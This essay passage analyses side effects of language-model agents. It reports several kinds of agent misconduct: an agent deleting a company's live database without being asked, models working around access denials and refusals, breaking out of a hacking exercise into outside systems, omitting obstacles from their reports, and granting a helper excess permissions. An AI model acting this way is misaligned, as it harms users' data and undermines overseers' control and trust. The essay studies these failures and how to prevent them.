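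Conitzer's informal theorem does not depend on an advanced AI's attitude towards its successors. It classes the ability to create other AIs in the world as dangerous and concludes that people will never build an AI with any dangerous ability if four assumptions hold. First, for every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to get through the inner barrier. Second, people test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. Third, that AI presses the button immediately. Fourth, people then stop building stronger AIs.

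Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. They require that developers foresee every dangerous ability and that abilities don't jump past the safe range between tests. The last assumption also depends on how people respond to a shutdown. They might strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the AI back on. The AI might even leave behind work that tricks them into restarting it outside the sandbox.

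## Side effects of language-model agents

Many agents now in use run on large language models. Software gives the model a request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model writes out which tool to use next until it reports that it has finished. A designer could subtract a penalty from the formula that the gridworld agents maximised, but a language model has no such explicit formula while it is working. Its behaviour comes from its training and written instructions, so a designer would have to put the penalty into the training, or into separate software that checks each action before it happens.

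### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software lets car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command to Railway, the firm that hosted the data, removed the database and its backups.

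According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had requested a deletion. The volume held the live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises some caution about the details, because part of the account comes from what the chatbot wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself.

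The agent had no backup to undo the deletion with. Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* reports that Crane at first said the newest recoverable copy was three months old. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive then helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion, and The Verge also says the company eventually got its data back. So the "significant data loss" in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) probably overstates the permanent damage. The 30-hour outage still left rental firms without the system they use to run their business.

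Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists his complaints about Railway: it carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and gave its access tokens broad permissions.

### What developers measure

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, includes several tests of whether a model does things that nobody authorised. In one of them, OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software for email, browsing, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation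 policy, written instructions that tell the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
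| Disruption of a service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In this test, the policy eliminated destructive actions by Sol and greatly reduced unauthorised transactions. It had no measurable effect on service disruption, which was already rare.

A second test is closer to the PocketOS case. Each run begins just after the model has met a barrier it should respect, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI turned off the other safeguards that might have stopped the models.

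OpenAI built another test after a July 2026 incident in which its agents left a hacking exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned one. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that Astra's score of zero on two planted targets doesn't show that it would respect every limit elsewhere.

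The largest test used 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model wrote a new final turn for each task, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, and Sol 73 times.

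That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra. At the same rate, a hypothetical million such tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI warns against applying the rate directly to outside users, whose tasks differ from its staff's. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A LessWrong review of the card, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects more bluntly to drawing broad conclusions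 about alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks.

Anthropic also tests for this kind of behaviour, and its card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that "reckless and destructive actions" fell substantially from the previous version. The card for its next models, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic studied the model's internal activity and found evidence that it represents these actions as transgressions while it carries them out. If so, better knowledge of the rules would not be enough to prevent them.

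OpenAI's tests use graders that look for particular kinds of misconduct, whereas SafeLife's side-effect score compares the outcome with a world without the agent. OpenAI's graders can therefore ignore harmless changes, but they may miss a harm that fits none of their categories.

### Scope, permission and access

The simplest way to limit side effects is to tell the agent in writing what it may do. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't cover whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated affected these results.

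One added instruction therefore made a large difference without a baseline or penalty weight, but someone had to think of the internet to write it. Like a list of forbidden effects, a written scope depends on someone anticipating the problem, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. A written scope can also specify which large effects the task requires, an advantage over a penalty. For example, an instruction to delete last year's test data authorises that deletion however large it is.

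When an agent asks permission, a person makes the decision, and can tell customers' bookings from test data without a formula. The agent must still recognise that a step is serious enough to ask about, and then wait for an answer. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often tried to ask (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). A computed measure of impact could help decide when an agent should ask, as Lindner and colleagues suggested.

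Access restrictions don't depend on the agent's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists sandboxing and configurable network access among its safeguards. A large enough gain on the task can outweigh an impact penalty, but it can't give an access token permissions it lacks. If PocketOS's agent had held a token valid only for staging, its mistake about the volume would have destroyed some test data at most. But people have to set the boundary in advance, and it blocks good and bad uses of the same tool alike.

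Codex has a more flexible version called Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI tested how models react to a refusal. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. Like a computed penalty, Auto-review uses software to assess each command as it comes, but the reviewer judges whether the command is safe without comparing the outcome to a world where the agent did nothing.

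### Training on judged examples

Developers also train models on examples of good and bad conduct. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied whether the effect of this training lasts after developers train the same model to be more helpful. Earlier work had mostly found that further training easily weakens a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. Plaut looked at ordinary requests that an agent can carry out dangerously, such as freeing as much space as possible on a nearly full disk.

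The tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates its tools, and a third scores the result. The scorer gives separate marks from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. It scores safety using a list of possible risks, written by people for each task and not shown to the agent.

Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models, 3,888 in all, and paired better attempts with worse ones. He then trained four models with publicly available weights to prefer the better attempt in each pair. These models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Each training run used half the tasks, and Plaut tested the model on the other half. He used a different scoring model for the test so that a trained model couldn't do well just by learning one scorer's quirks.

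All the open-weight models tested had poor safety scores at first, even though the developers of the four chosen for further training had already given them some safety training. The models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information. When a user asked for "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug for a patient, one model guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the record. After further safety training, the same model looked up the patient and asked the user for the dose.

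To measure how much of this improvement survived, Plaut defined persistence as

(Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H))

where S means training on safety, H means training on helpfulness, and S,H means safety first and helpfulness second. Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone and 1.0 after helpfulness training alone (invented scores). If it scores 2.26 after both, persistence is 1.26/1.5, or 0.84. That was the actual average: 84 per cent of the safety gain survived. In the reverse order, safety training wiped out nearly all the gain in helpfulness.

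This is encouraging, but across all the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Training on both scores together produced another point near the same line. Yet the training data included attempts that did well on both, typically by gathering information before acting. Plaut doesn't know whether the trade-off comes from the training method, too little data or a real conflict between the two aims. He tested only one method on one benchmark, and he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would make safety look more durable than it is.

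Judged examples can capture distinctions that no general impact formula contains. One of ToolEmu's tasks is to send firefighters to a burning building. Refusing may be among the least safe responses there, so inaction would be a poor baseline. But the judgement comes from the people who wrote the list of risks. Designers can read and change the weight on an impact penalty, but nobody can look up how much weight a trained model gives to a side effect on a task unlike the examples.

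OpenAI faced a similar conflict with a much stronger model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a planned October release because in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

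OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These omissions make unwanted effects harder for a user to discover afterwards. In the same month, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

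### No reported use of an impact measure

No developer appears to have reported using an impact measure on a language-model agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxing, code review, blocking classifiers and monitoring. Developers don't publish all their training methods, so one could be using such a measure privately.

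The closest thing to an impact measure in OpenAI's card is a statement that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they occur. This penalty applies only to misconduct that a grader recognises, so the model may learn to avoid only what the grader catches, a problem Soares and colleagues described. Astra's perfect score on the planted targets is some evidence that it learned more than this, since OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match that test.

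In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting agents by estimating three traits from a model's internal activity: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal. A controller would then adjust that activity until each estimate matched a level set by people. They haven't tested the idea. Even if it worked, it would limit how the agent works rather than the size of its effects. Reducing independence might have made PocketOS's agent ask before acting, but reducing persistence might not have helped, because the deletion took only one command.

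### Measuring the PocketOS deletion

The inaction baseline compares the deletion with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing after it found the credential mismatch. The staging task would have remained unfinished, the database would have stayed online, and customers would have kept adding reservations. Within nine seconds, the difference between the two outcomes was enormous. The stepwise baseline gives the same result, because the command took effect almost immediately. A starting-state baseline would catch the deletion too, but it would also count every reservation that customers made while the agent worked, and the agent could avoid those differences by blocking new bookings.

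The baselines differ more over what the agent should do next. As with the open front door, people would want the agent to undo the damage, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to, while the original inaction baseline does.

Whether reachability would have flagged the deletion depends on whether the agent can ask Railway for help. If it has to recover the records alone, it cannot reach any state that contains them, and the loss for those states is total. If it can ask for help, the records are recoverable and the undiscounted loss is zero. Discounting still gives a loss in that case, because recovery takes time. With a factor of 0.99 per hour (an invented value), a 30-hour recovery reduces reachability from 1 to about 0.74, so each affected state adds about 0.26 to the total before averaging.

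These calculations also assume that whoever does them knows what was on the volume. The gridworld agents had a perfect simulator, but even PocketOS hadn't realised how much access the token gave. An agent that thought the volume was part of staging would have predicted the loss of some replaceable test data, so its penalty would have been small and it might have deleted the volume anyway. Penalising only the impact an agent foresees makes sense for butterfly effects, but not for harm caused by carelessness.

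Even with a correct model of the system, false alarms would remain a problem. Coding agents routinely delete temporary files, and each deletion puts some exact state of the computer out of reach. Relative reachability weights all states equally, so it penalizes the loss of a log file as much as the loss of customer records of the same size. There are also too many states to list. A database with a million yes-or-no entries has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ of them. The measure would have to track something much coarser, such as whether a rental firm can still look up tomorrow's reservations, and someone who knows the business would have to choose what to track.

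None of the four companies involved was well placed to do the whole calculation. Anthropic trained the model without knowing PocketOS's systems. Cursor handled the agent's commands but had no obvious way to know what the volume was worth. Railway stored the backups with the live data and could have checked for another copy. PocketOS knew which records were essential to its customers.

Railway could have run a very crude reachability test by itself. Before deleting a volume, its software would check whether a recent copy existed anywhere else, and if not, it would hold the deletion and ask the owner. The test needs no model of the agent's abilities, and it would work the same way if the command came from a subagent or a programmer. That matters for agents like Astra, which, in one case flagged by OpenAI's monitor, set up a helper agent that ran every hour and gave it broader permissions than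 the helper's job required. But the test would protect only stored data, and somebody would have to design separate tests for payments, messages, and so on.
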